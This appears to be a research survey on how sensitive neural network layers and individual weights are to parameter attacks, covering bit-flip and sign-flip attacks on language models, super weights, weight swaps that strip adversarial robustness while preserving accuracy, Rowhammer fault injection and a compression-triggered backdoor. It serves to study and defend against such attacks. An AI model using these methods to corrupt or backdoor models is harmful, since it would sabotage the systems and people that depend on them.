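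A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of similar blocks. Researchers usually call each block a layer and count from zero, so layer 1 is the second block. Within a block, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token separately. It expands the token's list of activations to several times its length, then shrinks it again with the down-projection. The block adds the result to a running list of numbers that every later block uses.

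### Why most attacks change only a few weights

Most of this research comes from computer security. An attacker who tampers with memory has to flip each stored bit separately, so researchers ask how few flips would ruin the model. Galil and colleagues mainly study small numbers of flips because practical attacks often manage only a handful and fewer changes are harder to detect. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studies single flips because one is easier to cause than several.

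Computing time doesn't explain why other norms are so rare. One backward pass gives the first-order L2 sensitivity of every layer. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reports that calculating gradients for Qwen3-14B, which has over 14 billion parameters, took 67 seconds. An L2 ranking of the layers would be quick to compute, but security researchers couldn't use it to identify which stored bits to worry about.

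### What one flipped digit can do

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − b) × (1 + m)

Here s is the sign digit, e is the exponent, b is a fixed offset and m is a fraction between 0 and 1. Flipping s negates the weight. Flipping a digit of e multiplies or divides the weight by a power of two, which can be enormous. Flipping a digit of m changes the weight by at most 50 percent. An 8-bit integer format stores each weight as a whole number of equal steps, from −128 to 127. In a common version, the step size is the largest weight in the matrix divided by 127.

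The table shows how flipping one bit changes a weight of 0.5 in a matrix whose largest weight is 1. The bfloat16 format, common in language models, also has 16 bits but uses more of them for the exponent. The 8-bit format rounds 0.5 to 0.504 before the flip.

| Format | Lowest digit flipped | Sign digit flipped | Top exponent digit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 0.500488 | −0.5 | 32,768 |
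| bfloat16 | 0.503906 | −0.5 | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.512 | −0.504 | (no exponent) |

Every change in the table has an L0 norm of one, but in the first row, an example from Guo and colleagues, the largest change is 67 million times the smallest. We therefore learn very little from an L0 budget unless we also know how much each weight may change.

In the 8-bit integer format, flipping a weight's top bit changes it by 128 steps, the same amount for every weight in the matrix. The largest positive weight falls from 127 steps to −1, which is almost zero, while a weight of zero becomes the most negative value available. In floating point, a sign flip changes a weight by twice its own size, so the largest weights change most. A weight's size therefore predicts the damage from a sign flip reasonably well in floating point but poorly in 8-bit integers.

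Enormous changes to a weight provide little evidence about which layers are sensitive, because they can ruin a model even when the weight is chosen at random. Galil and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of one random weight in the first five blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a model trained to reason step by step, and its accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 78 to 6 percent. After 27 random sign flips in the same blocks, its accuracy was still 70 percent. More ordinary changes provide better evidence, such as setting a weight to zero, reversing its sign, or changing it within the range of its neighbours.

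### The discovery of super weights

The early down-projections first attracted attention in November 2024, when Yu, Wang and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight to zero could stop a model from generating text. In Llama-7B, average accuracy on a range of tasks effectively fell to zero. Removing one weight could also increase perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, about a thousandfold.

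In all the models studied in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, the most influential weight, called the super weight, was in the down-projection of an early layer, where it helped to produce an exceptionally large activation. Setting 7,000 other unusually large weights in Llama-7B to zero, including some larger than the super weight, reduced accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

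A July 2026 replication, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, tested the effect of removing super weights in ten models. Setting the largest weights to zero did no harm in two of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it. Size alone doesn't identify a super weight, because the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had a size of 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, which does depend on its super weights. The test removed only the largest weights, so the two resistant models may still have other critical weights.

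Qin (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, found that silencing between 3 and 10 whole neurons, rather than single weights, destroyed a model's language ability. The critical neurons were almost all in down-projections, and they clustered in what Qin calls the "outer layers". This agrees with the earlier work about which type of matrix is most sensitive, but perhaps not about which layers are. Qin's explanation is that these layers compress information just before the model produces its output, which would fit late layers better than early ones.

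### Sign flips in three reasoning models

Galil and colleagues attacked image classifiers by reversing the signs of large weights, and the same attack works on language models. They tested three language models on 50 mathematics questions and compared sign flips confined to the first five blocks with flips anywhere in the model. One version of the attack ranks weights by size alone, and the other also uses gradients computed on random input. The table lists the number of flips and the share of the original accuracy they removed.

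| Model and original accuracy | Blocks open to attack | Size alone | Size and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 78% | First five | 2 flips, 100% | 4 flips, 100% |
| | All | 7 flips, 100% | 100 flips, under 90% |
| Qwen3-4B, 86% | First five | 30 flips, 2.3% | 28 flips, 95.3% |
| | All | 14 flips, 100% | 4 flips, 95.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B, 94% | First five | 32 flips, 100% | 17 flips, 100% |
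| | All | 87 flips, 93.2% | 100 flips, under 90% |

The test had only 50 questions, but a fall from 39 correct answers to none is not due to chance. Random sign flips in the first five blocks did far less damage. After 100 of them, Qwen3-4B still scored 80 percent and Nemotron Nano 92 percent.

The results prove that the early blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and Nemotron Nano contain very damaging weights, but they don't rule out such weights in the later blocks. Access to more blocks never makes the best attack harder, so where the table shows the attack on the first five blocks doing better than the attack on all blocks, the latter missed better targets near the input.

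Results on Qwen3-4B suggest that weights in later blocks can matter too. Four flips selected from the whole model did as much damage as 28 selected from the first five blocks. At least one of the four was almost certainly in a later block, because otherwise the same ranking would have produced the same four weights when restricted to the first five blocks.

Two flips made Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking collapse into repeating the same stock sentence. This is surprising because the model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each block has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The flips were in the down-projections of two experts, one in layer 1 and one in layer 3, so many tokens would never have passed through either. Galil and colleagues suggest that the damaged experts corrupt some tokens and that attention then spreads the errors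 to the rest.

They support this explanation with a single exponent flip in the same layer 3 expert. The model used that expert for only about 4 percent of tokens. These included some in the question but not the first few in the answer, yet the answer was gibberish from the start. This is weaker evidence about sign flips than it seems, because the exponent flip made one parameter infinite or undefined, and such a value makes every sum it enters infinite or undefined too. But *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* also identifies a very small set of experts that matter far more than the rest.

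### Single flips within the normal range

Guo and colleagues excluded enormous changes by allowing a flip only if the new value lay between the smallest and largest weights already in that layer. They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. They called a flip critical if it alone brought accuracy below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

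In bfloat16, one flip was enough to reduce each model's score from between 53 and 77 percent to zero. Guessing would score well above zero, so the models had probably stopped giving answers in a recognisable form. The table shows how many different critical flips the study found. In the third column, the attack could change only the 8-bit weights. In the last column, it could also change the parameters that the 8-bit version leaves in floating point, such as biases and the scale parameters of normalisation layers.

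| Model | bfloat16 | 8-bit weights only | 8-bit weights and floating-point parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22 | 0 | 22 |

These counts are minimums, because the study tested only 100 candidate flips at a time. They are also the best of three runs, each scored on 100 questions, so small differences between models mean little. The number of critical flips did not rise steadily with model size.

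The last row suggests that Gemma3-12B is weak in its normalisation layers or biases. No single flip in its 8-bit weights was critical, but 22 were when the remaining parameters could change as well. Qwen3-1.7B seems to have the same weakness, but not the larger Qwen3 models, where including these parameters added at most two critical flips. Sun and colleagues also found normalisation layers to be the most fragile parts of an image classifier and a translation network.

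Guo and colleagues mapped the critical flips by layer in two of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many were in the down-projection of layer 1. When they excluded that matrix, they still found 18 critical flips, mostly in the down-projection of layer 0. In Gemma3-12B, which has 48 layers, the critical flips clustered in layers 11 to 17. Both models also had critical flips elsewhere, in several types of parameter.

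The rule that keeps changes within the normal range may allow larger changes in some layers than in others. One unusually large weight widens the range for its whole layer, so every other weight in that layer can move further than it could if all the weights were of similar size.

Flips chosen on MMLU also damaged performance on other tests. They reduced the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to zero on sentiment classification and school mathematics. On a set of easy science questions, Llama's score fell from 79 to 32 percent and Qwen's from 83 to 41 percent. These scores are still above chance, so the models kept at least some ability to choose among given answers.

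### Five ways of choosing a single flip

Which weights appear fragile depends on the method used to select them. Wang and colleagues compared five selection methods on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, using each to choose 64 bits in each model. They first converted the attacked matrix to 8-bit integers, so no flip could produce an extremely large weight. They then flipped the bits one at a time, restoring the model after every test.

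They then made the same flips, without searching for new targets, in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images and each contain one of the three language models. The table shows how many of the 64 flips removed at least a tenth of the original accuracy, measured on MMLU for the language models and on questions about images for the vision-language models. Where the table gives a range, it covers the three vision-language models built on that language model.

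| Selection method | Llama-2-7B | With vision | Gemma-2-2B | With vision | Mistral-7B | With vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Size and gradients | 12 | 9–12 | 0 | 0–1 | 13 | 12–19 |
| GDF | 5 | 4–5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1–2 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 62–64 |
| Progressive bit search | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5–11 | 45 | 39–46 |

The first two methods come from Galil and colleagues, and the other three use real text to choose their targets. No method was best everywhere. Every flip that AttentionBreaker chose harmed Llama-2-7B, but none noticeably harmed Gemma-2-2B, where progressive bit search found five harmful flips. Finding no fragile weights in a layer with one method is therefore poor evidence that the layer is robust.

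Ranking weights by size alone found almost no damaging bit flips, although two flips chosen that way had ruined Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The models were different and each test used only one flip, but the number format probably also matters. In 8-bit integers, flipping the top bit changes any weight in a given matrix by the same amount, so choosing the largest weights no longer produces the largest changes.

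The results carried over well to the vision-language models. The counts are similar, even though further training may have altered the weights and the same flip can cause a larger or smaller change in the new model. Sensitivity seems to depend more on particular positions, which remain sensitive after this training, than on the exact values stored there.

A stricter threshold would make the vision-language models look much more fragile, but the tests differ in how far accuracy can fall. Only one of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips removed at least half of Llama-2-7B's accuracy, while all 64 did so in the vision-language models built on it. Llama-2-7B began at 47.1 percent on a test where guessing scores 25 percent, so dropping to guessing would remove only 47 percent of its accuracy. The questions about images are open-ended, and accuracy on them can fall to zero.

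Wang and colleagues give no results by layer. Their design would also have limited any comparison between layers, because the two methods based on weight size covered only the first five blocks. They suggest that Gemma-2-2B may be more resistant because its activations have fewer or weaker extreme values, but they have not tested this.

### Small changes to whole layers in Phi-2

Evans and Tanner used a linear approximation to estimate the size, in the L2 norm, of the change to each layer needed to alter an output of Phi-2, a language model with 32 blocks. By this estimate, later layers, such as layer 30, are more sensitive than earlier ones because smaller changes are enough to alter the output.

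The approximation works best when the change is too small to alter which neurons are active. Evans and Tanner report a similar trend under low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler one and so alters many weights at once. Compressing later layers was more likely to change the model's output. They use the estimate to predict that compressing to a rank of about 1,900, down from 2,560, would leave the outputs they examined unchanged. Their more cautious lower limit supports compressing only to about 2,100.

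### Norm, damage, search or model?

The Phi-2 estimate and the bit-flip studies could both be right, because changing the norm that limits the attack can reverse the ranking of layers. Suppose an early layer has one weight with a gradient of 10 and negligible gradients elsewhere, while a late layer has a million weights, each with a gradient of 0.02. If the attacker may change one weight by ε, the damage is 10ε in the early layer and 0.02ε in the late one, so the early layer is 500 times as sensitive. With an L2 budget of ε, the damage is 10ε in the early layer and 0.02 × √1,000,000 × ε = 20ε in the late one, so the late layer is twice as sensitive. An early layer with a super weight and a late layer with widely spread sensitivity could differ in this way, although nobody has shown that Phi-2's layers do.

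The studies also measure different kinds of damage. Evans and Tanner look for the smallest change that alters an output, while the bit-flip studies look for changes that make the whole model fail. A small change near the end of a model may be enough to replace one word with another that was almost as likely. A change near the start may more easily ruin every answer, because the error passes through all the later blocks.

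The search method affects how fragile a model looks. Guo and colleagues ran an older method under their own range rule, so both methods used the same models, test and permitted changes. On sentiment classification, the older method needed 13 flips to ruin Qwen-1.8B and 31 to ruin Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while their own method needed one flip for each model. An earlier study had made 500 sign flips in Qwen-1.8B and left its accuracy at 94 percent. These comparisons keep almost everything fixed except the search method, but they report the number of flips and not which layers were flipped.

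The most sensitive layer also depends on the model. The best evidence here comes from a study that mapped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma3-12B using the same search, measure of damage and range rule. The critical flips clustered at the start of one model and well inside the other. However, this evidence comes from only two models, and the range rule gives each layer a different budget.

None of these studies changes the norm while keeping the model, the damage and the search fixed, so they can't show how much of the disagreement over Phi-2 comes from the norm. A simple first test would take a model with a known super weight and use the same gradients to compute, for each layer, the largest effect of moving one weight and the effect of an L2 change to the whole layer. Comparing the two would show whether the ranking of layers reverses, at least for small changes.

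## Does the ranking depend on which kind of damage is counted?

Yes, which of two layers is more sensitive can depend on whether we count loss on ordinary images or accuracy on attacked ones. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, took an image classifier trained to resist input attacks and retrained one layer at a time on ordinary images. Retraining the second convolution lowered the loss on ordinary images but destroyed almost all of the resistance to input attacks. Retraining the ninth raised the ordinary loss but preserved most of the resistance.

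Norms and budgets measure how much the weights change. Researchers measure the resulting harm separately, in at least four ways.

### Loss, accuracy, one prediction or adversarial accuracy

Sun and colleagues measure damage by the largest rise in the loss. Rakin, He and Fan (2019) use the drop in accuracy in *Bit-Flip Attack*. Their attack cut the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 69.8 to 0.1 percent by flipping 13 bits out of 93 million, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than 1 percent. Evans and Tanner look for the smallest change that alters one prediction, and Yu and colleagues measure adversarial accuracy.

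These measures can rank layers differently. For example, suppose a two-class network classifies ten images correctly, each with a margin of 1, and an input attack can lower any margin by up to 0.5. Within the budget, a change to layer A can at most lower one particular image's margin to −10, while a change to layer B can at most lower all ten margins to 0.2.

| Measure | Before | Layer A attacked | Layer B attacked | More sensitive layer |
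|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.31 | 1.28 | 0.60 | A |
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% | 100% | A |
| Adversarial accuracy | 100% | 90% | 0% | B |

The loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can raise it more than ten slightly weaker answers. Accuracy depends only on whether each margin is positive, and adversarial accuracy depends on whether each margin is large enough to stay positive under an input attack. If an attack on B could lower every margin to −0.1, accuracy would fall to zero while the average loss rose only to 0.74. B would then be more sensitive by accuracy as well, and A would be more sensitive only by loss.

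For a single prediction, the ranking depends on the image. If margins fall in proportion to the weight change, an attack on A needs an eleventh of the budget to change the label of its one vulnerable image, while an attack on B needs 1.25 times the budget. Only an attack on B can change the labels of the other nine images.

Attackers often maximise one measure of damage and report another. Accuracy changes in jumps as images cross the decision boundary, so it has no useful gradient, and a gradient-based attack has to raise a loss instead. The reported drop in accuracy may therefore be smaller than the largest drop possible within the budget.

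### An attack designed to preserve accuracy

The attack by Yu and colleagues has two aims that pull against each other: preserving ordinary accuracy and destroying robustness to input attacks. Their score combines them:

score = (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before) × (1 − robustness after ÷ robustness before)

Both ratios have a maximum of 1, which an attack reaches if it preserves all of the accuracy and removes all of the robustness. Yu and colleagues also treat an attack as a failure if it leaves less than 90 percent of the original accuracy.

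The tests used two networks, VGG19 and ResNet56, on CIFAR-10. Both had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images. Robustness usually meant accuracy on attacked images when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its range.

The L∞ version limits each weight's change to a set percentage of that weight's size. The attack uses 500 images that the network classifies correctly. It first raises the loss on attacked versions of these images, which destroys robustness. It then minimises the ordinary loss divided by the loss on attacked images, which restores accuracy while keeping robustness low.

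The L0 version exchanges pairs of entries within a chosen number of weight matrices. If two weights w₁ and w₂ have gradients g₁ and g₂, swapping them changes the attacker's objective by about

−(g₁ − g₂)(w₁ − w₂)

The attack picks pairs of weights at random and swaps a pair only if the estimated change in the objective is negative, since the attacker wants the objective to fall. With weights of 0.3 and −0.1 and gradients of 0.02 and −0.01, a swap lowers the objective by about 0.012. Each matrix keeps the same values in a different order, so a check on the average or spread of its weights would not detect the attack.

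### What happened to VGG19 and ResNet56?

The table compares chosen changes to VGG19 with random ones.

| Change | Accuracy, chosen | Adversarial accuracy, chosen | Score, chosen | Accuracy, random | Adversarial accuracy, random | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% | 0 | 80% | 45% | 0 |
| Up to 2% per weight | 78% | 38% | 0.15 | 80% | 39% | 0.13 |
| Up to 10% per weight | 77% | 8% | 0.79 | 78% | 34% | 0.24 |
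| Swaps in 8 matrices | 72% | 27% | 0.36 | 67% | 23% | 0.41 (failed) |
| Swaps in 12 matrices | 76% | 24% | 0.44 | 61% | 20% | 0.42 (failed) |
| Swaps in 16 matrices | 74% | 22% | 0.47 | 57% | 19% | 0.41 (failed) |

The 10 percent attack is the clearest success. It removes most of the network's robustness but lowers accuracy on ordinary images by three points, about as much as random changes do, so someone who tested the network only on ordinary images would miss the loss of robustness.

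The attack on ResNet56 was even harder to notice, because ordinary accuracy rose from 83 to 87 percent while adversarial accuracy fell from 49 to 1 percent with the same 10 percent budget. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so the attack probably recovered some of the lost accuracy by removing the robustness.

In VGG19, random swaps lowered adversarial accuracy further than chosen ones, partly because an image that the network already gets wrong also counts as a failure under attack. Among the images VGG19 still classified correctly without an input attack, the share it also classified correctly under one fell from 56 percent to 30 percent after chosen swaps in 16 matrices, and to 33 percent after random swaps. Choosing the swaps therefore helped mainly by preserving ordinary accuracy. With the 10 percent budget, the corresponding shares were 10 percent after chosen changes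 and 44 percent after random ones, so choosing the changes made the remaining correct answers much more fragile.

The score can also be misleading without the rule that an attack must leave at least 90 percent of the original accuracy. Random swaps in 8 matrices scored higher than chosen swaps, although the random swaps did more obvious damage. The chosen swaps only just passed the rule, leaving exactly 90 percent.

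Even two measures of robustness can disagree. Yu and colleagues also scored the attacks by each image's estimated distance from misclassification, much as in their depth theorem. For VGG19, the scores were close to those based on adversarial accuracy. For ResNet56, swaps in 10 matrices scored 0.45 by adversarial accuracy but zero by estimated distance, and swaps in 20 matrices scored 0.59 and 0.03, respectively. The distance estimate uses only the slope at the original image, so it can miss weaknesses that a multi-step input attack finds a little further away.

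### Narrower damage needs a smaller change

The attack on VGG19 barely did better than random changes at a budget of 2 percent per weight. Yu and colleagues conclude that the network is approximately safe at that level, but this holds only for damage to the robustness of all images at once.

When the attacks instead aimed to misclassify a single class, the same 2 percent budget reduced accuracy on that class to 11 percent, while accuracy on the other classes was still 77 percent. With a 10 percent budget, accuracy was 1 percent on that class and 80 percent on the others.

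They also attacked the robustness of one image at a time, using 100 images that had resisted every input attack they tried. Changing the weights by 2 percent, separately for each image, made all 100 vulnerable, though the network still classified every one correctly before the input attack. The same budget can therefore be nearly harmless or more than sufficient, depending on which kind of damage is counted.

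### More matrices, but which ones?

When the attacker could make swaps in 8, 12 and 16 matrices in VGG19, the score was 0.36, 0.44 and 0.47 respectively. Attacking more layers seems to help, with diminishing returns, although the attacker also changed more weights because each matrix had its own quota of swaps. Part of the increase from 0.36 to 0.44 also came from better ordinary accuracy, which rose from 72 to 76 percent.

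These results can't rank single layers, because the attack never changed one matrix alone. The number of swaps per matrix would also make such a ranking hard to interpret. In each VGG19 matrix, Yu and colleagues swapped 400 pairs of weights, or a number of pairs equal to 1 percent of the matrix's entries if that was larger. The first convolution in a standard VGG19 has only 1,728 weights, so 400 swaps could move almost half of them, compared with about 2 percent in the largest convolutions. An experimenter could separate the effects by keeping the total number of swaps fixed and placing them all in one matrix, then spreading them over several.

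The L∞ results have a similar limitation because that attack changed every layer, including batch normalisation, which the swaps did not change. Adding 32 layers to VGG19 raised the score at a 4 percent budget from 0.32 to 0.53, which is consistent with the depth theorem discussed earlier. Making the network 2.5 times as wide had little effect on the score, which was 0.30.

Yu and colleagues' theory includes a one-layer attack on networks with a single hidden layer. They prove that if the hidden layer is wide enough, changing only the first weight matrix can leave an image correctly classified while causing the network to misclassify another image close to it. They choose a direction v perpendicular to the original image, then add a small multiple of v to the weights entering each neuron that favors the rival class and subtract it from the weights entering each neuron that favors the correct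 class.

As in the depth theorem, the original image's logits stay the same. But if an input attacker moves the image slightly along v, the weight change pushes every neuron's result in the direction that favors the rival. For a color image with 3,072 pixel values, a pixel budget of 8/255 and a weight budget of 0.001, the push is about 0.096 per neuron. With enough active neurons, the pushes add up to more than the margin.

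The theorem requires that, at every hidden neuron, the outgoing weights for any two classes differ by more than some constant c. This is stricter than it looks. If the weights resemble random numbers, the smallest such difference shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the layer's width, so a wider layer may never meet the theorem's conditions. The argument still works if the differences are large on average among the active neurons, which is much more plausible. The proof shows that a one-layer attack of this kind can exist, but it doesn't compare the first layer with the output layer.

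Evans and Tanner trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to behave normally until someone compressed its last layer. Reducing the rank of that layer's weight matrix from 10 to 8 lowered ordinary accuracy only from 85.9 to 85.1 percent. But among images with a small white square in the corner, it raised the share assigned to the attacker's chosen class from 10.1 to 96.2 percent. Evans and Tanner deliberately trained this weakness into the network, so the result is little evidence about the last layers of ordinary networks. But it shows that a test of ordinary accuracy can miss almost total damage of another kind.

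A later version of Yu and colleagues' paper, published in 2023, proves that nearly perfect attacks exist under both the L∞ and L0 norms. It also reports large losses of robustness in networks trained with several defences against input attacks. Research on defences has since broadened to cover several types of parameter attack at once. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) reports that the PARDEF method lowered the success rates of different attacks on ResNet, VGG and DeiT models while keeping performance high. If an attack preserves accuracy, a defence against it also has to be judged by adversarial accuracy.

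### Which layers provide the robustness?

Bakiskan and colleagues asked which layers make adversarial training work. They trained a ResNet and a VGG network on CIFAR-10, using either ordinary images or attacked ones. They then froze some of each network's layers and retrained the others from scratch on the other kind of image. As a control, they also retrained the same layers on the original kind.

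Measuring only accuracy would miss much of the effect of the early layers. When the first five convolutions of the ResNet came from adversarial training and the rest from ordinary training, adversarial accuracy was only 1.4 percent, compared with zero when all the layers came from ordinary training. But the loss on attacked images was 19.8 instead of 44.2, so the network was still almost always wrong, but much less confidently. Bakiskan and colleagues give the example of a two-class network that assigns the wrong class a probability of either 0.51 or 0.99. Accuracy is zero in both cases, but the losses are 0.71 and 4.61.

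Retraining one layer at a time gives results closer to those of a layer-wise attack. The table shows the results of retraining single layers of the adversarially trained VGG network on ordinary images.

| Layer retrained | Ordinary loss | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial loss | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 79.9% | 2.38 | 42.5% |
| First convolution | 0.59 | 82.0% | 5.96 | 11.6% |
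| Second convolution | 0.54 | 83.5% | 13.03 | 2.1% |
| Ninth convolution | 0.95 | 80.7% | 7.27 | 29.9% |
| Last convolution | 0.78 | 81.0% | 4.36 | 37.3% |

Even when we count only damage under input attack, the ranking of the first and ninth convolutions depends on whether we measure accuracy or loss. Retraining the first lowered adversarial accuracy more than retraining the ninth did, but raised adversarial loss less. On ordinary images, retraining the ninth raised both accuracy and loss, so whether it did damage there also depends on the measure.

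Retraining itself explains little of the 28-point gap between the second and ninth convolutions. When Bakiskan and colleagues retrained these layers on attacked images instead, adversarial accuracy was 42.4 and 39.8 percent, respectively. They ran each experiment only once, so there are no error bars, but a 28-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

Retraining the second convolution scores 0.95 on Yu and colleagues' measure, higher than any of their attacks on VGG19. Changing one layer can therefore remove nearly all the robustness without reducing accuracy, at least when there is no limit on how far its weights may move. This result doesn't show how small a change would be enough. Retraining also optimizes the weights to work well on ordinary images, so some other change to the ninth convolution might do much more harm.

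A single layer can remove a network's robustness, but when Bakiskan and colleagues tried the reverse, they could not make a network robust by retraining any single layer. They took a network trained on ordinary images and retrained one layer on attacked images, and adversarial accuracy never rose noticeably above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

Convolutions mattered more than batch normalisation in these tests. In the VGG network, retraining the second convolution on ordinary images left adversarial accuracy at 2.1 percent, while retraining the normalisation layer after it left it at 35.0 percent. Sun and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they changed ten weights in each type of component. Retraining can change every weight in a layer, which gives convolutions a larger effect because they have far more weights.

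Bakiskan and colleagues explain why early layers matter by tracking how an input attack spreads through the network. At each layer, they divided the size of the change in activations by the size of the original activations. This ratio grew rapidly in the early layers of the ordinarily trained network, while adversarial training kept it much smaller. If early layers amplify the disturbance too much, later layers may not be able to correct it. In the VGG network, freezing just the first four convolutions at their ordinarily trained weights made adversarial training of the rest fail completely.

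### Worst-case changes give a different answer

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, measured damage to robustness by attacking one layer at a time. They attacked the input images of an adversarially trained ResNet18, kept the attacked images fixed, and then changed one layer's weights to raise the loss on them as much as possible. They limited the L2 norm of the change to 10 percent of the norm of the layer's weights. The worst-case loss may be higher, because an attacker could adapt the images to the changed weights.

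The most fragile of the highlighted layers was the first convolution in the network's last block. Changing it raised the adversarial loss by 12.94 and lowered adversarial accuracy by 53 percentage points, from 53.6 percent. Changing the second convolution in the second block of stage 2 raised the loss by only 0.09 and lowered adversarial accuracy by 2.9 points.

Attacking another late convolution lowered accuracy as much as attacking the most fragile one, but raised the loss by a different amount. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to differences in the probabilities the network assigned to the images it misclassified. Accuracy was also close to zero in both cases, so it could hardly distinguish the two layers.

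Bakiskan and colleagues got the opposite order for the same two positions in a very similar ResNet. Retraining the late convolution on ordinary images lowered adversarial accuracy from 48.4 to 37.1 percent, while retraining the stage 2 convolution lowered it to 31.3 percent. Both studies measured adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the kind of damage can't explain the reversal. The order most likely reversed because the studies changed the weights differently. Bakiskan and colleagues trained them for good performance on ordinary images with no budget, while the other study searched for the most harmful weights within a budget.

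Zhu and colleagues measured the damage only on attacked images, but the worst-case weight changes may also have ruined accuracy on ordinary ones. A network that can no longer recognise ordinary images will fail on attacked ones too, so a large rise in adversarial loss does not prove that a layer is especially important for robustness. Measuring ordinary accuracy after the same weight changes would distinguish layers that matter specifically for robustness from layers that matter for everything the network does.

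## Why has research concentrated on attacks on inputs?

Two reasons seem most likely. Anyone who uses a network can send it an input, whereas changing its weights usually requires breaking into the system that stores them. A small change is also much easier to define for an image than for a set of weights. Both obstacles to attacking weights are documented, but it is an inference that they led researchers to concentrate on inputs, and some popular input attacks face similar obstacles.

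### How large is the imbalance?

In 2020, Sun and colleagues wrote that parameter corruptions had "drawn limited attention in the community" and that studies of vulnerability mostly dealt with adversarial inputs. A year later, Khalid and colleagues still called fault-injection attacks "emerging" in a survey that also covered input attacks.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) wrote that the list had more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 when it stopped growing in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced a continuation of the list. Nobody seems to keep a similar list for parameter attacks, so the ratio of papers on the two kinds of attack is unknown.

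Attacks on weights are fairly common in some fields. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe existing bit-flip attacks on weights as extensive, and look for new targets in the compiled programs that run networks. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) reviews attacks and defences.

The shortage is clearer in verification, where researchers try to prove that a network cannot misbehave within stated limits. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes that every notion of robustness in that literature concerns changes to the input, which is a slight exaggeration. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) deals with changes to weights, and the bounds that Tsai and colleagues derived in 2021 can also certify predictions against such changes.

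### Weight changes under other names

Part of the imbalance comes from vocabulary. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* explains that engineers call a network's ability to tolerate hardware faults "resilience". They commonly argue that networks tolerate faults well because the computation is spread over more neurons than the task needs. This literature is large enough to have a systematic review, *Resilience of deep learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2024), which covers both fault analysis and ways to harden networks.

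Research on quantisation even shares some mathematics with research on parameter attacks. Sun and colleagues note that Alizadeh and colleagues made networks more tolerant of rounding by penalising the L1 norm of the loss gradient during training. Multiplying that norm by the attack's budget gives exactly the first-order rise in loss from an L∞ parameter attack. Researchers who study flat minima also calculate the worst rise in loss near the trained weights, as in the sharpness measures of Kwon and colleagues. They usually aim to improve accuracy on new data, so a search for papers about attacks would miss most of their work.

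These fields only partly fill the gap, because accidental faults seldom come close to the worst case and flat-minimum methods usually change all the weights together instead of comparing layers.

### Who can change the weights?

Changing a stored parameter requires access to the storage, and Sun and colleagues concede that an attacker with such access has already breached the system's security. An attacker who changes only inputs may need nothing more than a web form. Many input attacks assume that the attacker can read the weights to compute gradients, but anyone can do that with a published model. Altering the copy that someone else is running is much harder.

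However, an attacker can alter memory without permission to write to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. The attacker has little control over how many bits flip and where. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, call flipping multiple bits simultaneously "highly difficult in practice", but argue that a single flip is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's chosen trigger.

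The threat from fault injection depends on the equipment and the target. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really* considers the cost of the equipment, whether the attack works remotely, whether the attacker must open the chip's casing, and how precisely the fault lands. Attackers may need less information than many studies assume, since *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* describes an attack that doesn't require them to know the weights.

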